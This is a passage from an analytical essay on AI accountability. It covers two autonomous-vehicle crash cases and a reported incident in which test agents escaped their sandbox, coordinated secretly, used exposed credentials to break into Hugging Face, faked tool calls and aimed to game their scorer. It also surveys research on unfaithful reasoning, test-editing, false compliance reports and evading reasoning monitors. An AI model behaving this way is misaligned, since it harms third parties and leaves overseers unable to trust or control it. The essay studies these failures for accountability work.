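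The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It added that the woman had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department had not supervised testing enough.

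Formally, this is a list of causes. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Yet words such as "failure", "inadequate" and "insufficient" imply a standard of conduct. A list based on counterfactuals alone would also have included the older software's mistakes. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, so the crash depended on the older software as much as on the operator's distraction. The statement of probable cause omits the software's mistakes, presumably because everyone expected experimental software to make some, and focuses on the people and organisations that should have guarded against them.

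Only the operator was held criminally responsible. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. This outcome is consistent with the NTSB's findings, because a poor safety culture may not amount to a crime. But a court with only the log and the camera footage would have seen clear evidence of the operator's failure and almost none of Uber's.

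### The crash in Key Largo

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had trouble getting the car's data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but needs the driver's supervision. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside the SUV and died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

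The car had recorded the moments before the crash and sent the data to Tesla. According to press accounts of the trial, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have this data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then found it on a chip from the car. Tesla acknowledged in court that its servers had held a copy but denied hiding anything.

The plaintiffs used the data to claim that the car had detected the danger but had neither braked nor warned McGee. Tesla pointed out that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Both sides could be right about the causes, so the data did not settle whose job it was to prevent the crash.

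Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) explains that Tesla has defended such cases by blaming the driver. That defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. But the Key Largo crash harmed bystanders, who had no say in how McGee used the car. Before the trial, the judge held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective despite McGee's carelessness.

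McGee had repeatedly triggered Autopilot's warnings for inattention. If staying attentive was his duty alone, every warning is evidence against him. But if Tesla also had a duty to stop inattentive people from using Autopilot, the same warnings show that the car had detected the problem and let him continue using it. Both readings fit everything in the log, so the log can't be used to choose between them.

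In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought Tesla's design and introduction of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla's 33 per cent share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

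The jury could not have derived its 33 per cent from Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, because those are not shares. It did not have to explain how it reached the figure. Causation matters even less to the punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of what Tesla has to pay. They are meant to punish, so the jury had to judge how far Tesla's conduct fell below what the law required.

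Some of the evidence for that judgement had nothing to do with the car's computer. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla later complained that references at the trial to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Such statements are relevant to what buyers could expect the system to do, as Buiten and colleagues say of marketing in general. The parties argued about what Autopilot detected and did, and about what Tesla and McGee should have done, but why Autopilot acted as it did seems to have mattered little.

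Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or hold a new trial. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Electrek reported at the time that Tesla had indicated it would appeal, so a higher court may still change the result.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they act. In July 2026, the company was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to the public, on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran many copies of both models as separate agents in closed environments, with some of the usual safeguards off to measure their full abilities. Agents found a way onto the internet, used login credentials that other people had left exposed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face,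 which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* covers the months before the intrusion and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' conduct, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning.

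Wijk and colleagues established that each agent was instructed to attack a particular program using one specified flaw, and was warned that it would fail if it used any other method. The agents therefore had no permission to attack Hugging Face. But many of them had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

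OpenAI also tested the effect of different instructions. In preliminary experiments, agents with the instructions and surrounding software of one of its commercial products attacked systems outside their task less than 1 per cent as often. This shows that the choice of instructions mattered, but whether OpenAI should have used the commercial version in a test of the models' full abilities depends on how well it had secured the environment.

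### What the agents' reasoning added

From the outside, the agents' conduct could look innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously mapping out what it could do.

Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did so.

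If people had written these things, a forum would reject any claim that they had misunderstood the rule. The lesson for OpenAI is instead that clearer wording alone would probably not have been enough, because the agents could state the limit and still exceed it.

The reasoning also revealed relationships that were not in the instructions. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. In one case, an agent asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first one complied. The agents had set up something like a forum among themselves, but OpenAI had given it no authority.

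The two reports disagree about motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that most mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fake success. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 seemed to be mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or earlier attempts, although Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

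The disagreement over the agents' motive matters more for preventing a repeat than for deciding who was responsible. If OpenAI removed every published solution from the agents' reach, agents trying to understand the scorer would still have a reason to break out. OpenAI would be responsible for failing to contain the agents under either motive.

Forums should be careful with this evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of the technique, aimed at the scorer rather than at people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, but anyone relying on a log has to know which description applies to it.

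Wijk and colleagues also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Experiments on faithfulness have shown that even an honest chain of reasoning may not report what produced an action. OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, so no one could question the agents further. This made the debating phase of accountability impossible, although the model's recorded reasoning was available.

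### What OpenAI's people knew

Wijk and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, because the agreement on the scope of their work excluded both. On these points, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report, which lists several early warnings:

- **May:** During training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
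- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **4–6 July:** Heavy activity by the agents made the store unavailable. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it with new restrictions.
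- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were communicating again the next day and found another way onto the internet.
- **19–20 July:** Three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised that its agents were probably responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The appeal to hindsight is a fair excuse for the response to the first notes in May, which were strange and did little harm, but it is weaker for 27 June, when responders had already identified the message board.

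OpenAI also writes that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was. Responders had learned of the board on 27 June, so people in the company had the information, but it did not reach the leaders who needed it. To decide whether anyone failed in a duty, a forum would need to know whether the on-call staff were required to report such a discovery, what rule they applied when they let the run continue, and who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI's report does not answer these questions. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must respond to such incidents and who has the authority to stop them, which suggests that these responsibilities had not been clear enough.

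Another question is whether OpenAI should have monitored agents' reasoning during research tests earlier. It already had a program for monitoring reasoning, but had concentrated on agents writing code inside the company. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This shows that monitoring would have been valuable, but whether OpenAI should have used it earlier depends on what its own safety rules required and what it knew about the models. Establishing that requires evidence from the people who made the decision.

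OpenAI's review found that cheating and unauthorised probing increased during the research model's training, which had sometimes rewarded them. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. The review identifies a likely cause of the later conduct but does not say who was responsible for checking what the training rewarded. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

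Congress has directed the NTSB to investigate accidents, and the NTSB chooses what to examine. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's invitation, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They received no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they say that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where the report indicates it. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their findings. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, by law if necessary. The strongest argument for this is that the company under investigation is still the main source of information about its own duties.

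### Which views the cases support

The Tempe crash most strongly supports the view that an explanation should be organised by assigned responsibilities. The log explains almost all of the car's behaviour, but the main criticism of Uber is that it failed to supervise operators and plan for mistakes it should have expected. Someone who knew only how the software worked would not have known that Uber had these responsibilities.

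Of the three cases, Key Largo best supports the view that a causal explanation is enough. The jury applied legal standards to facts from the data, much as Doshi-Velez and colleagues would recommend. But the plaintiffs also needed evidence about what Tesla had told drivers and allowed them to do. The dispute over the missing data supports the view that people must give the account as well, because only Tesla could answer for what had happened to the car's recording of the crash.

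The Hugging Face intrusion shows most clearly why a system's reasons can matter. Without them, investigators could have mistaken a limit the agents ignored for one they had never understood. But the decisions of 27 June and 7 July matter more for judging OpenAI than anything the agents wrote, and investigators can explain those decisions only through documents and people.

These three cases cannot establish a general rule. They became well known because the harm was serious and somebody had the power or the invitation to investigate. In each, a company had also made people responsible for supervising the system, which makes duties especially prominent. If a sensor broke in a properly maintained machine, investigators might have much less left to ask once they had found the fault in the log. Still, the Tempe crash alone refutes the claim that knowing how a system produced its behaviour always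 settles who failed in which duty.

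## Whether a system's own account can be believed

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion read reasoning written by OpenAI's agents to learn what the agents had understood about their limits. They could compare it with thousands of messages and commands, but a forum often has little besides the system's own account. This account is good evidence to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the behaviour. An unfaithful account can still be fluent, relevant and consistent with everything else the forum knows, so the forum has to consider how the system produced it.

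### Recorded reasons and generated reasons

If S1 were a BDI agent, its explanation would include the belief that the other route was clear because the program had used that belief to select the plan, and S1 would have done something else without it. The explanation would therefore be faithful to the program, provided that the logger recorded every relevant event, nobody altered the log, and the English phrases match the stored expressions. An engineer could test this by restoring S1's beliefs and running the program again. A faithful explanation can still report a false belief, as it would here, since the route was blocked.

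A language model produces text in small pieces, choosing each one according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. It produces explanations the same way, so when someone asks why it gave an answer, it generates new text that fits the conversation. Developers train it to write things that people find helpful and convincing, but this does not ensure that an explanation matches the calculation behind the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering is better evidence, since the answer depends partly on it, but the answer can also depend on parts of the prompt that the reasoning leaves out.

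Many agents combine the two. If a language model chose among S1's plans, the log would prove which plan it chose and when, but any reason in the log would be generated text. A forum would have to find out which entries the software recorded and which the model wrote.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding something that influences its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. They gave test questions features that pointed towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an expert's supposed opinion. The features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

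In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. They used six kinds of hint and counted how often a model mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an account was not evidence that it was faithful.

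Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

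| Hint | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

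The result also depends on how the reasoning is judged. A second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. This difference would matter to a forum because a hiring system can mention an applicant's postcode without disclosing that it used the postcode in its decision.

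People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 87.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6 per cent. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may simply be giving short answers to multiple-choice questions.

Omissions may also follow a pattern. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A body certifying a medical system would want to know about helpful hints too, since a system that gets its good results from leaked answers will fail on new patients.

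These experiments involve artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two questions that required opposite answers, and justified each with a different argument. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. Passing such a test would not prove that a model's reasoning is faithful. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the criticism that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether they reflect what happened inside it.

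### Reports on finished work

When an agent reports on a job, a forum first needs to know whether the report mentions what the agent did. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one task was to write a function that recognises palindromes regardless of punctuation, but one test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents had to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and they were told that the task counted as accepted once every test passed.

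Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen in 69 per cent and DeepSeek in 65 per cent, by editing the tests or by writing code that treated the contradictory case as an exception. These three models recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95 per cent of the cases where they cheated, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27 per cent.

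"Cheating" may be a harsh word for some of this, because the instructions conflicted. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying the specification took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 further attempts. But the conflict does not excuse the reports, because an agent that notices a contradiction can mention it regardless of how it resolves it. GPT-5.6 had also never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers asked it about hypothetical dilemmas, so its statements about what it would do were poor evidence of what it did.

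Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 models in simulated organisations, where the only way to complete a job was to break a rule. For instance, an agent had to send a payment that needed two signatures and had one. The researchers established violations from the tools' own logs and the state of the server, and ignored what the agents wrote. They then had a language model classify the final reports from 178 runs that ended in a violation. Adding up their figures for the individual models gives the following totals:

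| What the final report did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely reported compliance | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 |
| Left the violation out | 2 |

In one run, an agent published a status update without the required approval, notified thousands of subscribers, and reported that the update was "still a draft". The 49 reports in the second row are more interesting for the dispute between causal and responsibility-based explanations. They described what the agent had done, but gave a supervisor who did not know the rule no reason to object.

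The 178 runs are not a random sample of agents' work, because Lee and colleagues drew them from tasks on which an agent broke the rule only after being told to keep going until it had finished. But the problem also occurs outside simulations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real programming sessions and measured two recurring problems, including "overselling", in which an agent suggests that its work is more complete, or more thoroughly checked, than the session record indicates.

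### Changing the norms that a model cites

Nguyen and colleagues took a more favourable view of generated reasons in their "Follow the Norm" experiment. They accept that a model's rationale may not describe the process behind its choice, but they treat it as testimony, arguing that whoever holds a system to account judges the explanation it gives. They showed that further training on inverted rules about fairness made LLaMA justify its choices by self-interest, and that an instruction to be honest and fair reversed this.

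The ordinary rules came from a dataset based partly on online discussions of everyday disputes, and another language model wrote the inverted ones. After training on the inverted rules, Pixtral gave self-interested reasons in about 65 per cent of the sampled answers, while Qwen still cited moral principles in about 70 per cent. LLaMA described its new purposes in respectable language, and sometimes defended concealment as setting a clear boundary.

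In a test of 1,819 items, two other language models judged whether each action matched the rule that the model had stated. By the main judge's scores, the action did not match the rule in 1.4 per cent of cases for LLaMA without extra training, 17.7 per cent after training on the inverted rules, and 25.2 per cent after training on the ordinary ones. So even well-meant training may have made the stated rule a worse guide to what the model did. However, the two judges agreed only weakly on this measure, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

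None of this shows that a cited norm produced the choice, because the same training could have separately changed which norm the model cites and what it chooses. The comparison with testimony is useful if one takes it further than Nguyen and colleagues do. A court checks a witness's story for consistency, compares it with documents and other witnesses, and can punish perjury. A model's rationale also needs to be checked against other evidence, but the threat of punishment has no obvious equivalent for a model.

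### A separate report with its own reward

In December 2025, Joglekar and several colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to write "confessions". After answering, the model receives a request for a second text, which should identify the instructions that applied, say whether the answer followed them, and mention any doubts. A confession is therefore close to an account organised by responsibilities, with the instructions as the duties. It also has the drawback that critics see in such accounts, since the model judges itself.

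The reward is the important part of the design. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the answer and the confession get separate scores, and the confession's score depends only on honesty. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes certain tests, but it edits the tests instead, and the grader fails to notice and gives the answer full marks. The model can then confess without losing those marks, and it earns more for honesty. Denying the edit would add nothing to the answer's score and would risk the marks for honesty.

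*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rarely failed to confess their misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests. There is also some evidence that honesty training carries over to new situations. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on only 770 examples of a model truthfully saying whether its previous answer to a factual question was correct. Dietz and colleagues report that these models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives.

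A low rate of unconfessed misbehaviour is encouraging, but it covers only the failures the tests provoked and the researchers could recognise. A model can confess only what it recognises as a failure. If it misreads an instruction or states a false date it has no reason to doubt, it can honestly report that it complied. Similarly, S1 could not report breaking a rule about aftershocks that nobody had given it. Dietz and colleagues also object that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so in theory it could make that work worse.

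### Asking a model what it has left out

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows why asking for a separate report may not be enough. The experiment used logs in which an agent sends a database query and then a broader one. The tool accepts the broader query, but the results never arrive. The user then asks a question that only those results could answer.

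Rocchia gave 100 such logs to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to answer the question and then fill in a structured record, with a section for anything unresolved. The model mentioned the missing results in 29 of the records and wrote in the other 71 that nothing remained open. With a shorter form that had no such section, it mentioned the missing results in 5 cases. A second run on the same logs gave almost identical figures. In that run, 30 records mentioned the missing results, and each time the accompanying answer had mentioned them too.

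Rocchia's experiment was not a replication of OpenAI's work, because the model had no training in confession, wrote its record together with the answer, and was reporting on a log of somebody else's actions. Rocchia also disclosed having developed the tool that the longer form came from. Still, the experiment is evidence against a simpler substitute for confessions, in which a company just adds an "unresolved issues" box to its agents' reports.

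Before the experiment, Rocchia asked the model whether any query had failed to return data, and it correctly answered yes for all 110 logs that had passed the basic checks. The model could identify the missing data when asked about it. This supports Bovens's view that a forum must be able to question an actor, though the forum has to know enough to ask the right questions.

### Why pleasing accounts are easy to teach

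If developers reward a model for reports that satisfy their reader, they may teach it to satisfy the reader. Suppose a model has failed at a task. An honest report of the failure earns a reward of h. A false report of success earns s if the grader believes it and costs c if the grader sees through it. If the grader catches false reports with probability p, a false report earns on average

(1 − p) · s − p · c

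and training favours it whenever this is greater than h. With s = 1, c = 1 and h = 0.2, lying pays as long as p is below 0.4, so a grader that caught one false report in three would still be teaching the model to lie. It would also be teaching the model which lies work, because only the undetected ones earn anything.

Confessions change this calculation by giving an honest confession the same reward as a successful denial (h = s). Honesty then has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. But this works only if the grader of confessions has some way to learn the truth. Otherwise, it will reward a convincing denial, or a convincing admission of something that never happened, as much as an honest admission.

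Systems can make false admissions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned a control model in which nobody had planted any bad behaviour, and the model still confessed to wanting to maximise engagement and data. The confession was specific and sounded sinister, but its details came largely from the wording of the question. A forum that asks leading questions can therefore get an admission from an innocent system, as police can from an innocent suspect.

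Using self-reports to punish a model during training can also penalise honest work. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two detectors of cheating in programming tasks, one based on self-reports and one trained on observed behaviour. In one set of runs, the self-report detector gave honest, successful solutions an average cheating score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 from the other detector. A model trained against the self-report detector would lose a substantial part of its reward for honest work.

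Experiments with reasoning also suggest that a system's own account may be unreliable. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Ozer and Nti cite research in which models learned to hide their cheating from monitors that read their reasoning.

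Developers still find written reasoning useful but have become more cautious about it. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra evaded monitoring in some tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text, and judged it less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. The company concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. For a forum, the absence of incriminating reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than it was for earlier models.

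### Checking the account against something else

Asking the system again is a poor check on its account. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are very stable but fit other models about as well as the model giving them. A model may consistently repeat a generic description of AI systems learned from its training data.

Independent logs are better, and the simplest to use. In Rocchia's experiment, a program that checked for a query without a result could have refuted the claim that nothing remained open. But a log is independent only if the agent cannot write the relevant entries. One agent that Lee and colleagues tested had to submit a regulatory return that lacked a signature. It added a note that the chief financial officer had approved the return by email, submitted the return, and then presented the approval as a fact in its final report. Anyone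 who checked the report only against that note would have found no discrepancy.

Investigators can use logs to see what an agent did, and they can test its stated reason by changing the inputs and running the system again. Suppose April's employer uses a language model that ranks her low and gives a gap in her career as the reason. An investigator could submit her application 100 times as it stands, 100 times without the gap, and 100 times with the gap but a different race. If removing the gap made no difference but changing her race did, the stated reason would be false or at least badly incomplete. The repetitions matter because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

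This method needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings, which companies do not always keep. It also tests only the factors somebody thinks of. If two factors would each have been enough for a low ranking, removing only one would leave the ranking low, just as changing a single vote would not have changed the winner of the 11–0 election.

A more ambitious approach uses the system's internal states. Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights that turn a model into an honest reviewer of its own responses. These weights are switched off while the model works, so they cannot affect its answers. They tested this on a version of the Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk favoured answers that mentioned a country's population in brackets.

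When asked about its responses, the model never reported exploiting a quirk. With the additional weights switched on, it identified 96.6 per cent of the responses that exploited one and correctly cleared 95.3 per cent of the others. An ordinary copy of Llama that had not learned the quirks reviewed the same responses and identified only 46.1 per cent of those that exploited one. The difference suggests that the model with the additional weights used information that the ordinary copy lacked.

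These results come from one artificial case, and the researchers trained each version of the reviewer only once. The most accurate versions, at 96 per cent overall, also slightly altered the internal states they were reviewing. Versions that left those states intact were 85 to 87 per cent accurate overall. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar technique with an average success rate of 66 per cent across eight settings, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier method.

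Without special training, models seem to have little insight of this kind. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the calculations inside eight models in some trials but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The answers gave no information about whether a change had been made. One model gave the same answer, that nothing had changed, in all 94 altered trials and all 96 unaltered ones. In two of the eight models, stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right, but only slightly better than chance.

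### Results that would justify relying on self-reports

How accurate a self-report must be depends on what the forum will do with it. Suppose that 20 of a system's 1,000 responses break a rule, and that a reviewer matches the best accuracy that Dietz and colleagues measured. The reviewer would catch about 19 of the 20, but it would also flag about 46 of the 980 compliant responses, so roughly seven in ten flags would be false. Such a reviewer would be very useful for deciding which responses to investigate, and the absence of a flag would be fairly reassuring, but its flags would be a poor basis for a sanction.

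Before relying more heavily on self-reports, a forum would need results from cases in which independent logs had established the truth. These cases should include kinds of misconduct that nobody had trained the system to report. The results should give the rates of both false admissions and omissions, because a system can reduce one by increasing the other. They should also compare the system's report with the conclusions of an outsider who has read the same log, as Dietz and colleagues did with the ordinary copy of Llama. If the outsider is as accurate, the forum does not need the self-report.

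The system's account would then have to stay accurate even when the system had an incentive to misreport. The most informative test would be to take a system whose developers had rewarded it for successful work over a long period and ask it about failures that its graders had missed. Independent researchers would have to repeat the test for each major version, since Astra's reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's.

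No published result yet comes close to meeting all these conditions. But some self-reports need much less support because others can check them. When S1 reports that its rules did not allow a mapping flight, the operator can look up the rule in S1's program and the time stamp on its map.

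## How to judge the quality of an accountable explanation

A faithful explanation can still be of little use to a forum. S1 could truthfully report every turn it made without mentioning that rescue ranks above delivery. Only testing can show whether an explanation helps people judge responsibility correctly, but according to the systematic review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, researchers most often evaluate people's trust in a system and their understanding of it instead. Some studies measure trust with a single question, such as whether the participant trusts a system to assess the fat content of food.

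### What the satisfaction scale measures

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces a version with eight statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements are that the explanations:

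- help the person understand how the system works
- are satisfactory
- contain sufficient detail
- appear complete
- show how to use the system
- are useful for the intended goals
- show how accurate the system is
- help the person judge when to trust it

Winikoff used similar items in the 2026 experiment on contrastive explanations.

To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was needed to measure satisfaction. They set aside one about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing. The scale had good internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 out of a possible 1. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements.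 Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30. The difference was large, but with so few raters it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

This is modest evidence that the scale measures satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues only hypothesize that satisfied people understand a system correctly, and they recommend measuring understanding, reliance and performance separately.

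The scale is especially unsuitable for judging responsibility because people cannot notice when an explanation leaves out a duty they have never heard of. If the mapping team had forgotten a promised survey, as in the earlier example, an operator who did not know about the promise could truthfully say that S1's account seemed complete.

Asking people to rate an explanation's completeness separately from their satisfaction with it may not help much. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) examined people's ratings of explanations in 30 scenarios. Ratings of completeness, consistency, feasibility and trust largely rose and fell with satisfaction, so they may partly reflect one general impression.

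Explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy, according to research cited in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a study by Lage and colleagues in which people found more complex explanations less satisfying. A thorough account of everyone's duties could therefore score lower on satisfaction than a short one that omits most of them.

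*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where the trust is justified, so more trust is not always a good result.

### Measuring what a forum needs

An examiner should first measure how faithful the account is to the events. The examiner can compare each statement with independent records and count how many the records confirm, contradict or leave open, and should also count the important events that the account omits. To test a stated reason, the examiner can rerun the system with changed inputs, as with April's job application. *Explainability*, by Omeiza and Kunze, lists this and several other methods for testing faithfulness. In data staining, for example, researchers plant a misleading pattern in the training data and check whether the explanation reveals that the system relied on it.

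Coverage of the responsibilities that applied requires a different comparison:

coverage = duties the account addresses / duties that applied

Someone other than the account's author has to list the duties from contracts, rules and interviews before reading the account. Two people could do this separately and compare their lists, in case one misses an unwritten duty. The examiner should also count the irrelevant duties in the account, because otherwise an account that listed every rule could get full marks. The result should name the missing duties, since a single percentage can hide a serious omission. Many of the agents' reports in Lee and colleagues' simulations described a violation without calling it one, so they would score well on faithfulness but poorly on coverage.

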